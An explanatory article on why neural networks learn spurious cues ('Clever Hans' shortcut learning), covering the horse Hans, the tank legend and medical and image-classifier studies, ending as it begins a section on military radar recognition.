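# Why neural networks fail unexpectedly in use, and what explanations of them can and cannot show

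## How can a neural network be right for the wrong reason?

A neural network, a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, can give right answers by relying on an unintended cue. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to such cues. For example, a network that sorts X-rays into healthy and ill may respond to a mark that one hospital puts on its films. The mark is a spurious cue because it goes with the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. The network scores well while the connection holds and fails when it breaks, often with no outward warning. This matters most in medicine and the military, where someone must decide beforehand whether doctors or soldiers may rely on a system. In medicine, that decision requires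 certification, a formal finding, based on evidence, that a system is safe and effective enough for a stated use. Armed forces base their decision on trials and analysis that they call test and evaluation.

### The horse and the questioner

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who taught him for about four years and showed him free of charge. The horse tapped out numbers with his right forefoot and moved his head for yes and no. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He gave the factors of 28, worked out dates, and spelled words using a table that assigned a pair of numbers to each letter. In September 1904, after two days of tests, thirteen observers, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a statement that ruled out tricks, as well as unintentional signs of any kind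 then known.

Stumpf's collaborator Oskar Pfungst found the sign before the end of the year. As he described in his 1907 book *Clever Hans*, he mixed problems whose answer the questioner knew with problems whose answer nobody present knew. With numerals on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the answer and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men told each other their numbers and repeated the problems, he got 29 of 31 right. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not.

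So Hans got the answer by watching a person who already knew it. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans took this as the signal to start. When Hans reached the expected tap, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20 times. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but didn't move until 14, Hans tapped 14 times.

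Pfungst also reconstructed how the horse had probably learned this. Von Osten set out wooden pins and balls, spoke the number words, and gave Hans a piece of carrot or bread when the count came out right. Most of what Hans saw and heard changed from lesson to lesson and meant nothing to him. The only constant was the movement of von Osten's body just before the reward. Von Osten meant to reward counting, but he was equally rewarding attention to his posture, which the horse was capable of.

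Von Osten also had an explanation for the failures. He held that Hans could tell when questioners did not know the answer and lost respect for them. This was plausible to a believer, but false. A faithful explanation reports what determined the output. There was better evidence that Pfungst's explanation was faithful, because anyone who knew the cue could use it to produce right and wrong answers at will. The same standard applies to post-hoc explanations of neural networks, in which a separate method explains a trained network's output afterwards.

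### What training rewards

A network that reads X-rays is one long calculation. It takes the brightness of each pixel, multiplies these values by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through simple functions. It repeats these steps through many layers, then outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the patient is ill. Training usually begins with random weights, so the estimate is useless at first.

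Training requires labelled examples, here X-rays with a known diagnosis. A formula called the loss turns the gap between the network's output and the label into a penalty. The most common loss for sorting examples into categories, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a penalty of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. The computer uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the average penalty. It moves every weight a small step in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples, often many thousands of times.

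The loss depends only on outputs and labels, not on the reason behind an answer. The shadow of an infected lung and the metal token that a radiographer lays on the film are both patterns of pixels, and training strengthens the response to either one as far as it helps to predict the label. A lasting sign differs from a passing one in how it behaves in other places and at later times, which the training data do not cover. A developer cannot simply check the network's reasons afterwards by looking inside it. All its weights are open to inspection, but a large network has millions of them or more, and they do not form a rule that a person could follow. A model is called an opaque model, or black box, if people cannot read off the basis for a given output even with full access to the model.

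Developers therefore judge networks by testing them. An internal test uses cases held back from training but gathered in the same way and at the same places as the training data. An external test uses cases from places or conditions that supplied no training data. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that internal testing shows whether a result holds for new cases from the same population, and so detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples. External testing helps show whether the model also works in other settings.

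The usual score in medical work is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The external test covered 894 women, 434 of them with malignant tumours, which gives almost 200,000 possible pairs of one malignant and one benign case. The AUC was 0.91, meaning that in about 91% of those pairs the woman with the malignant tumour had the higher estimate. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, dividing every estimate by 100 would not change it, even though the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women at extreme risk. For this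 and other reasons, Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUC, however high, is enough to call a model useful. The AUC also does not show which features produced the ranking.

### A worked example

Suppose that half the patients in a training set are ill, and that each X-ray contains two clues. One is a hospital marker, which agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases, perhaps because the ward for very ill patients has its own machine. The other is a true sign of disease, which agrees in 85%. Given the diagnosis, the two clues are independent, so the marker is no more likely to be wrong when the sign is wrong. At a second hospital, the sign is as reliable as before, but the marker is random. The table shows the results for 2,000 patients at each hospital.

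| | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both clues correct | 1,615 | 850 |
| Only the marker correct | 285 | 150 |
| Only the sign correct | 85 | 850 |
| Neither correct | 15 | 150 |
| Score from following the marker | 95% | 50% |
| Score from following the sign | 85% | 85% |

A choice between the two clues is needed only when they conflict. The odds of illness start even. If the marker indicates illness and the true sign indicates health, the marker multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the sign divides them by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The result is about 3.4 to 1 in favour of the marker, which is the ratio of 285 to 85 in the table. The best rule for the training hospital therefore follows the marker whenever the clues disagree. It also follows the marker when they agree, so its yes-or-no answers don't depend on the true sign. It scores 95% at the training hospital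 and 50%, the same as guessing, at the second hospital.

Nothing went wrong in training. The marker is the best rule for the training data, and it would also win on an internal test, because it agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of the held-back cases too. A developer who compared the two rules on that test would reject the sign, even though it is the one that works everywhere. More patients from the same hospital would only make the 95% figure more precise. It would help to add patients from the second hospital, because once they made up more than about 22% of the training set, the marker's overall agreement would drop below 85% and the sign would become the best rule. This holds only if nothing else in the picture reveals where it was taken, since a network that could tell the hospitals apart could keep using the marker at the first.

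The AUC shows the same pattern, though less starkly. A well-trained network would estimate the probability of illness at about 99% when both clues indicate illness, 77% when only the marker does, 23% when only the sign does, and 1% when neither does. Ranking patients by these estimates gives an AUC of about 0.98 at the training hospital but 0.675 at the second, while the sign alone would give 0.85 at both. The network's confident estimates are also wrong at the second hospital, where 85% of the patients it rates 99% likely to be ill are actually ill.

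The change between these hospitals is an example of a distribution shift, in which the cases in use differ from the cases in training. With real data, nobody has the table, and a fall in AUC has more than one possible cause. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite an external test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the data used to build the models to 0.64 in the new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike, which makes patients harder to rank whatever the model relies on. A good result at one new hospital doesn't rule out reliance on a marker either, because the new hospital may share the old one's marker.

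### Shortcut learning

Reliance on a spurious cue is called shortcut learning, a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of real use. It distinguishes them from the other rules a network might learn. Some rules fail even on the training examples. Others fit those examples but fail on held-back cases of the same kind, which is overfitting, and an internal test exposes it. Shortcuts pass the internal test and fail only when the data change in some systematic way, whereas the intended rule still works after that change.

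In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules would have solved the original task: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on pictures of the original kind cannot show which of these rules a network has learned. Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification for cases where many different models do equally well on test data like their training data but behave differently in use.

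Three of the same researchers stress in *Shortcuts*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, that position and shape are both valid solutions under the training conditions, so there is no reason to expect a network to use shape rather than position. People expect it to because they sort by shape themselves. A network relies on the hospital marker because the marker is the more reliable clue in the training data, but position and shape are equally reliable, so the network uses whichever it can pick up more easily. Which one is easier depends on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image, could not have taken the position shortcut. The usual training methods also favour simple functions, and cross-entropy loss drives little further learning once a simple predictor works.

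Geirhos and colleagues argue, drawing on animal psychology, that a model should not be credited with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. They support this with a story about rats that seemed to run a maze by telling fine shades of colour apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019, which is weak evidence but can be traced to a named person.

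### The tank story

The best-known story about a neural network learning a shortcut has no known source. In one common version, the United States Army wanted a network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the rest. It classified every test photograph correctly. When the Pentagon tried its own photographs, the network did no better than chance. Somebody then noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees alone on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

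In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions of the tank story and looked for the event behind them. The earliest printed version Branwen found is from 1992, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. In it, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Other versions set the work in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The cue that distinguishes the tank photos also varies between clouds, shadows, the time of day, and a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Versions that cite a source cite a recent retelling, and the chain of citations usually ends at Dreyfus.

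Branwen thinks the legend may have started with an audience member's comment at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in an email that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks in photographs. He had pointed out that the picture with the tanks was plainly taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone ever checked. Branwen guesses that the speakers were Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Their project's image processing removed overall brightness, so it could hardly have had the fault in the legend. By Kanal's account, the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Nobody could then publish a rebuttal,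 and Branwen thinks Fredkin's suspicion came to be retold as something that had happened.

Branwen thinks that the story does harm because it exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely even out the brightness of images and train on randomly altered copies. Convolutional networks respond more to edges and shapes than to average light, and most are first trained on huge, varied collections of pictures. Models tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on tend to lose accuracy without failing completely. In a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, the accuracy of an older kind of classifier on cars fell from 57% to 36%. Branwen argues that if the fault were both serious and common, people could cite plenty of deployed systems instead of a fiction from fifty years ago. Branwen worries more about systems that pursue a badly chosen goal with great skill.

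These defences work well against differences in average brightness but much less well against a hospital marker. A metal token has sharp edges, which a convolutional network detects well, and correcting for brightness does not remove it. Partial failure is not very reassuring either, because a model whose AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.675 still looks as if it works and may stay in use longer than one that fails completely. Branwen also expects the problem to limit itself, since mistakes supply examples for the next round of training, but that requires somebody to find out the right answer and record it.

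It is fair to ask for real examples, though, because the tank legend doesn't show how often shortcuts occur, how much they reduce accuracy, or which test would have caught them. Researchers who build tools for finding shortcuts also need real faulty models to test them on. Even the more recent story of a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow comes from a classifier that its makers deliberately made faulty. Researchers have since examined radar recognition of real tanks for the same weakness.

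Branwen's collection includes a first-hand account of a classifier that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and his team trained on photographs of 54 classes of insects. The specimens lay in alcohol, sorted into boxes by class, and the students photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, so the classifier could tell the class from the bubbles. It did surprisingly well. The problem was revealed by a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that scores each part of the input for its share in the output. Drawn over the photograph as a heat map, or saliency map, the scores lay on the bubbles and not on the insects. Dietterich's advice afterwards was always to randomise, which here would have meant photographing the specimens in mixed order to break the link between class and day, even if nobody had thought of bubbles.

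## Which medical systems were found to rely on the wrong cues?

Researchers have found networks relying on unintended cues in chest X-rays, hip X-rays, photographs of moles, slides of tumour tissue and video of operations. Most of these networks were research models with no established role in treating patients, and researchers built several of them to study the problem. The clear exception is a skin-cancer product approved for sale in Europe.

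### Telling hospitals apart

The best-known case is close to the worked example of the hospital marker. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from written reports also counted cases in which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

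The researchers trained a convolutional network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai together. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-back images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the images from Indiana. Within each training hospital, it scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The network can score higher on the pooled set than on either part because most of the pairs that the AUC counts in the pooled set combine an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can rank those pairs correctly without any information from the lungs.

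To measure how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia, Zech and colleagues ranked patients by the pneumonia rate at their hospital and ignored the images. This gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC was this high because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the cases without pneumonia came from NIH. If every pneumonia case is paired with every case without pneumonia, the hospital alone ranks about 73% of the pairs correctly. Another 25% or so are ties, which count half, so the total is about 0.86.

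A separate network, trained to name the hospital, was right for over 99.9% of images from each hospital (22,050 of 22,062 from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai). Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to the metal token that marks left or right in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, though, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the network picked up subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

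These results show that a network could use the hospital as a cue, but not that the pneumonia network did. To test that, the researchers assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals changed. The researchers trained a new network on each set, then tested it on held-back images from the two hospitals and on the images from Indiana.

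| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, internal test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, knowing the hospital didn't help predict it, and the network did about equally well on both tests. The more the rates differed, in either direction, the better the network did on the internal test. Since the number of patients and the overall rate of pneumonia stayed the same, this improvement is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia. The network did not improve on the Indiana test, where its performance appeared to decline. The decline is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the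 lowest result (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

The original network, trained on pooled data from NIH and Mount Sinai, had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). But pooling made the internal test overstate how well the network would work elsewhere. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia in the internal test, but only 23% in Indiana. A hospital that relied on the internal result would have had far more false alarms than it expected.

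### COVID-19 detectors

In the NIH and Mount Sinai data, the hospital was a strong but imperfect cue to the diagnosis. In 2020, many developers of COVID-19 detectors accidentally made the source of an X-ray a perfect cue. Few X-rays of patients with the new disease were available, so the developers took these from one collection and X-rays of people without it from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then matched the diagnosis in every case. Methods that train a network to ignore the source of an image cannot help here, because the source completely determines the diagnosis in the training data.

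*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee; preprint 2020, final version in Nature Machine Intelligence 2021) examined what neural networks learn when trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Developers had generally published instructions for building their networks instead of the trained networks, so the team built a representative network, varied it in small ways, and audited hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The findings therefore apply to faithful copies of the published detectors, not to the originals.

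The researchers built their first dataset as the developers had. The COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the images without COVID-19 came from the NIH. The second dataset was meant to be fairer, with all its images from the region of Valencia in Spain. However, the images without COVID-19 came from one hospital, while the COVID-19 images came from several, at a different time. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

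The networks scored AUCs above 0.99 on internal tests. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. They describe this as a loss of half the performance, which makes sense if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC for guessing, because the margin above guessing fell from 0.49 to 0.26 in the first case. The networks trained on the Valencia images also failed to generalize to other data, so taking all the images from one region did not solve the problem.

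A fall like this can have causes other than reliance on the wrong cues, and the researchers tested some of them. Simpler networks did no better on the external test, so the size of the network did not explain the fall. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently. Images from scientific papers tend to show visible lung damage, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the gap in performance remained when the researchers relabelled the Valencia images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

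The researchers then looked for the cues, starting with heat maps. Some highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look, but others highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the corners, or the diaphragm. The style of the markers differed between the COVID-19 images and the others. Such heat maps suggest which regions matter, but they do not show how the network's output would change if those regions changed.

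Next, the researchers trained generative networks, which produce images, to make an X-ray without COVID-19 look as if it came from the COVID-19 collection, and the reverse. To discourage needless changes, they also trained the networks to restore the original when a converted image was converted back. The networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably switched their answers when given the converted images. So the detectors were using something that the conversion had changed, but this could have been the lungs, the markers, or both.

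To separate these, the researchers took one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped only the markers by hand. In the image without COVID-19, the new marker raised the detector's estimated probability of the disease from about one in a million to about one half. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect when swapped. In the COVID-19 image, the marker swap cut the estimated odds of disease by a factor of almost 280, more than any of the 1,000 random patches did. The estimated probability was still about 98.8%, so the detector was also using other cues in that image.

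The researchers tested the patient's position in the same way. The shoulders tended to be at the top edge of the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the others. Moving the shoulders up in an image without COVID-19 raised the estimated probability of COVID-19, although it stayed below 1%. These edits correspond to Pfungst's deliberate head movements. They give much better evidence than the heat maps alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cue without altering the lungs, and the estimate changed.

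The detectors probably harmed few patients, if any. According to the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021), DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used them in clinical care, since they mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals did deploy COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

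### Cues inside a single hospital

A network trained and used in a single hospital can still have these problems, because departments differ too. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it was right for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the ward patients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department as a cue for pneumonia. The researchers found out why the task was so easy only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

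*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied the same hospital system in more detail. It used 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, along with records about the patients and how the hospital had handled them. From the image alone, the model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. It could also identify the type of scanner, with an AUC of 1.00, and predict whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79. Records of the hospital's handling, without the image, predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89, because staff treat a patient differently when they already suspect a broken hip.

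The researchers then changed the test patients rather than the images. They paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one from a similar patient without a fracture. Matching by age and sex left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.76. Also matching by body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. When they added the scanner, the department, the priority of the order and other details of how the hospital handled the case, it fell to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The model had apparently been detecting the circumstances in which fractures occur rather than the fractures themselves.

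A model can avoid relying on such cues. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip-fracture model that William Gale's team had trained on emergency patients in Australia. The model's AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Gale's team had about twice as many training images as Badgeley's, and fractures were four times as common in them. Their system also cropped each image to the hip joint and kept much more of the detail than Badgeley's did. Badgeley's team kept their model simple so that they could compare many models quickly, and they had only 572 training images with fractures. The Australian records had fewer details to match on, so the comparison is not quite equal.

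A model's use of the patient's circumstances matters more when a doctor combines its answer with what he or she already knows. It might not matter if the model works alone and its answers are right. A doctor who knows that a patient has just fallen may treat the model's warning as new evidence, even though the model has partly inferred the fall from the image. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that took account of the overlap. The loss is small, but a doctor would find it hard to correct because nobody would know how much evidence had been counted twice.

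### Cues that work at every hospital

Testing a network at a new hospital may not reveal that it relies on a wrong cue, because that hospital's images may contain the same cue. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show such a tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and pass tests at other hospitals, since they use tubes too. It could then miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, those who have just arrived and have no tube yet.

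Some of the COVID-19 detectors' performance on external images may also have come from cues. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the body from front to back or from back to front. These networks had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher even on external images. If the disease is more common in men in both places, a detector can gain from recognising men in both. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both datasets. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the detectors' total performance came from real signs of the disease. This is plausible but less secure than their other findings, because a network's ability to recognise sex shows that the cue was available, not that the COVID-19 detectors used it.

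A study of cancer found that networks can also rely on the wrong cues when those cues are biological. Pathologists examine thin slices of tumour under a microscope, and separate molecular tests detect biomarkers, features such as gene mutations that guide treatment. Several groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers from the microscope images, which would be faster and cheaper. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Muhammad Dawood and colleagues, analysed these networks and was published in Nature Biomedical Engineering in March 2026. The team used more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer, according to the University of Warwick's announcement, *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*.

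One of the biomarkers was a mutation in the gene BRAF. It often occurs together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA, so a network can predict the mutation by recognising tissue changes that go with the instability. This works as long as the two occur together. The researchers tested for such shortcuts by looking at subgroups in which every patient shares the suspected cue, for example only tumours with the instability, or only high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially within these groups, where the cue cannot help to tell patients apart.

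A network that made some use of the instability would lose accuracy in this test even if it also used direct signs of the mutation. The important questions are how much accuracy remains and whether it adds anything to what doctors already know. On some tasks it added little. According to Technology Networks, the networks predicted biomarkers with just over 80% accuracy, compared with about 75% from the tumour's grade alone. Grade measures how abnormal the cells look, and pathologists already record it. The researchers still see a use for these networks in research and in deciding which patients to test first, but not as a replacement for molecular tests.

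Surgeons' habits can also create a cue that works almost everywhere. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that guide keyhole removal of the gallbladder by labeling each pixel of the camera image as safe to cut, dangerous to cut, or background. The 2,627 images came from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries, but experienced surgeons everywhere put their instruments and point the light where it is safe to cut. A network that followed the instrument would therefore score well on an internal test, and also on a test at a new institution with experienced surgeons.

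The researchers looked for pairs of video frames in which the instruments had moved but the tissue had hardly changed. A network that relied on the anatomy should label both frames the same way. The researchers measured the overlap between the two sets of labels, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. The overlap averaged 0.87 across 23 short clips, but was 0.67 in the worst clip. In some frames, the area labelled as safe grew around the instrument. The researchers also brightened parts of the test images. When the extra light fell within the area the network had labelled as safe, 5% of the pixels it had labelled as dangerous changed to safe.

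They reduced both effects by changing the training images. Pasting two pictures of instruments at random positions in each image raised the average overlap to 0.91 and the overlap on the worst clip to 0.77. Pasting black shapes with the same outlines barely helped, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from hiding parts of the picture. Training with random patches of extra light cut the share of pixels that changed from dangerous to safe from 5% to 1.5%. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed about the same, as expected, because the instruments and light in those images still predict the right answer.

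Nobody had marked the true safe and dangerous areas in the paired frames, so this test measures whether the networks' labels are consistent but not whether they are correct. Protserov and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest for trainee surgeons, who may put an instrument in the wrong place and then see the network label that place as safe, but they have not yet tested this with less experienced surgeons. The networks in the study were research models, although members of the same group had earlier deployed a model of this kind.

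### A skin-cancer product on the market

Dermatologists use a magnifying camera to photograph moles that might be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They often mark these moles with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the ink affected a network trained on more than 120,000 images and already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 melanomas and 107 benign, both with and without ink.

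Without ink, the network detected 22 of the 23 melanomas and wrongly flagged 17 of the benign moles. With ink, it detected all 23 but wrongly flagged 58. When Winkler and colleagues cropped out the ink, false alarms dropped to 3, and the network still found every melanoma. The problem was hard to see from the AUC, which fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink raised the scores of benign moles and melanomas alike, so their ranking changed much less than the number of moles above the warning threshold.

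Because the moles were the same, the experiment gives good evidence that the ink changed the network's answers. Winkler and colleagues suggest the reason may be that ink was more common around melanomas in the training images, which would make it a cue for cancer, but the experiment did not test this.

Scale bars, which many cameras add to pictures to show the size of a mole, had an even larger effect. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a market-approved network from the German company FotoFinder. They digitally added six different scale bars to images of 130 moles, again 23 melanomas and 107 benign. Without a scale bar, the network correctly cleared 87.9% of the benign moles. With four of the six scale bars, it cleared between 0% and 43.9%, so in the worst case it flagged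 every benign mole as a possible melanoma. The other two had no significant effect on this figure. The researchers advise doctors to keep scale bars out of the images unless the developer has taken specific measures against the problem.

In both experiments the errors were mainly false alarms, which can lead to needless worry and surgery but do not hide a cancer. A cue can also cause a model to miss a cancer. Protserov and colleagues describe a study by a team led by Meike Nauta of research models trained on a public collection of skin images in which coloured calibration charts appeared only beside benign moles. The team inserted the charts into images of malignant moles and showed that the models had learned to associate a chart with a harmless mole.

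## Has the same been found outside medicine and in recent large models?

Yes. Researchers have found reliance on spurious cues in photo classifiers, radar recognition of military vehicles, network monitoring, language models, and models that answer questions about images. Larger models and broader training data have reduced some of these faults but not removed them. The best-known example is an image classifier that had won several international competitions, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2019), a Berlin research institute whose staff helped find the fault.

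### The photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a prize-winning Fisher-vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of a picture as a long list of numbers and weights them. The other was a convolutional network. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 80% and 82% respectively. Average precision here measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above the rest.

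The researchers drew heat maps for both classifiers. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's often highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, in both the training and test sets. Nobody had noticed the tags, although the collection had been a standard benchmark for almost a decade.

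A few heat maps can't show how often a model uses a cue, and nobody can study thousands of them, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had a computer sort them. Their method shrinks the heat maps to one size, links each map to the maps most like it, and picks out groups of maps with many links to each other and few to the rest. For horses, it found four groups. In one, the heat lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it lay on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. A person still has to decide whether each group's cue is legitimate, but only has to judge four groups instead of every picture.

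The researchers then edited pictures to test the cue. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Erasing the tag barely affected the neural network. The researchers tested individual pictures and did not count results over the whole test set, but these results agree with the clusters. The Fisher-vector classifier behaved similarly with other objects. It recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture, and labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

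The neural network had a different fault, introduced by a routine technical step. It needed square inputs, so the researchers padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use as a cue. The researchers missed this when they checked heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only by clustering. They believe the network ignored the tag because it had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and horses.

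### Military vehicles on radar

Radar researchers have documented something close to the tank legend in real data. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Since the late 1990s, the main public test for recognising vehicles in these images has been MSTAR, a dataset from two United States military research agencies. It shows ten military vehicles, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. In the standard test, a model trains on images taken at 17° below the horizontal and is tested on images taken at 15°. The vehicles stand on similar flat grassland in both sets. Modern networks identify about 99% of the test images correctly.

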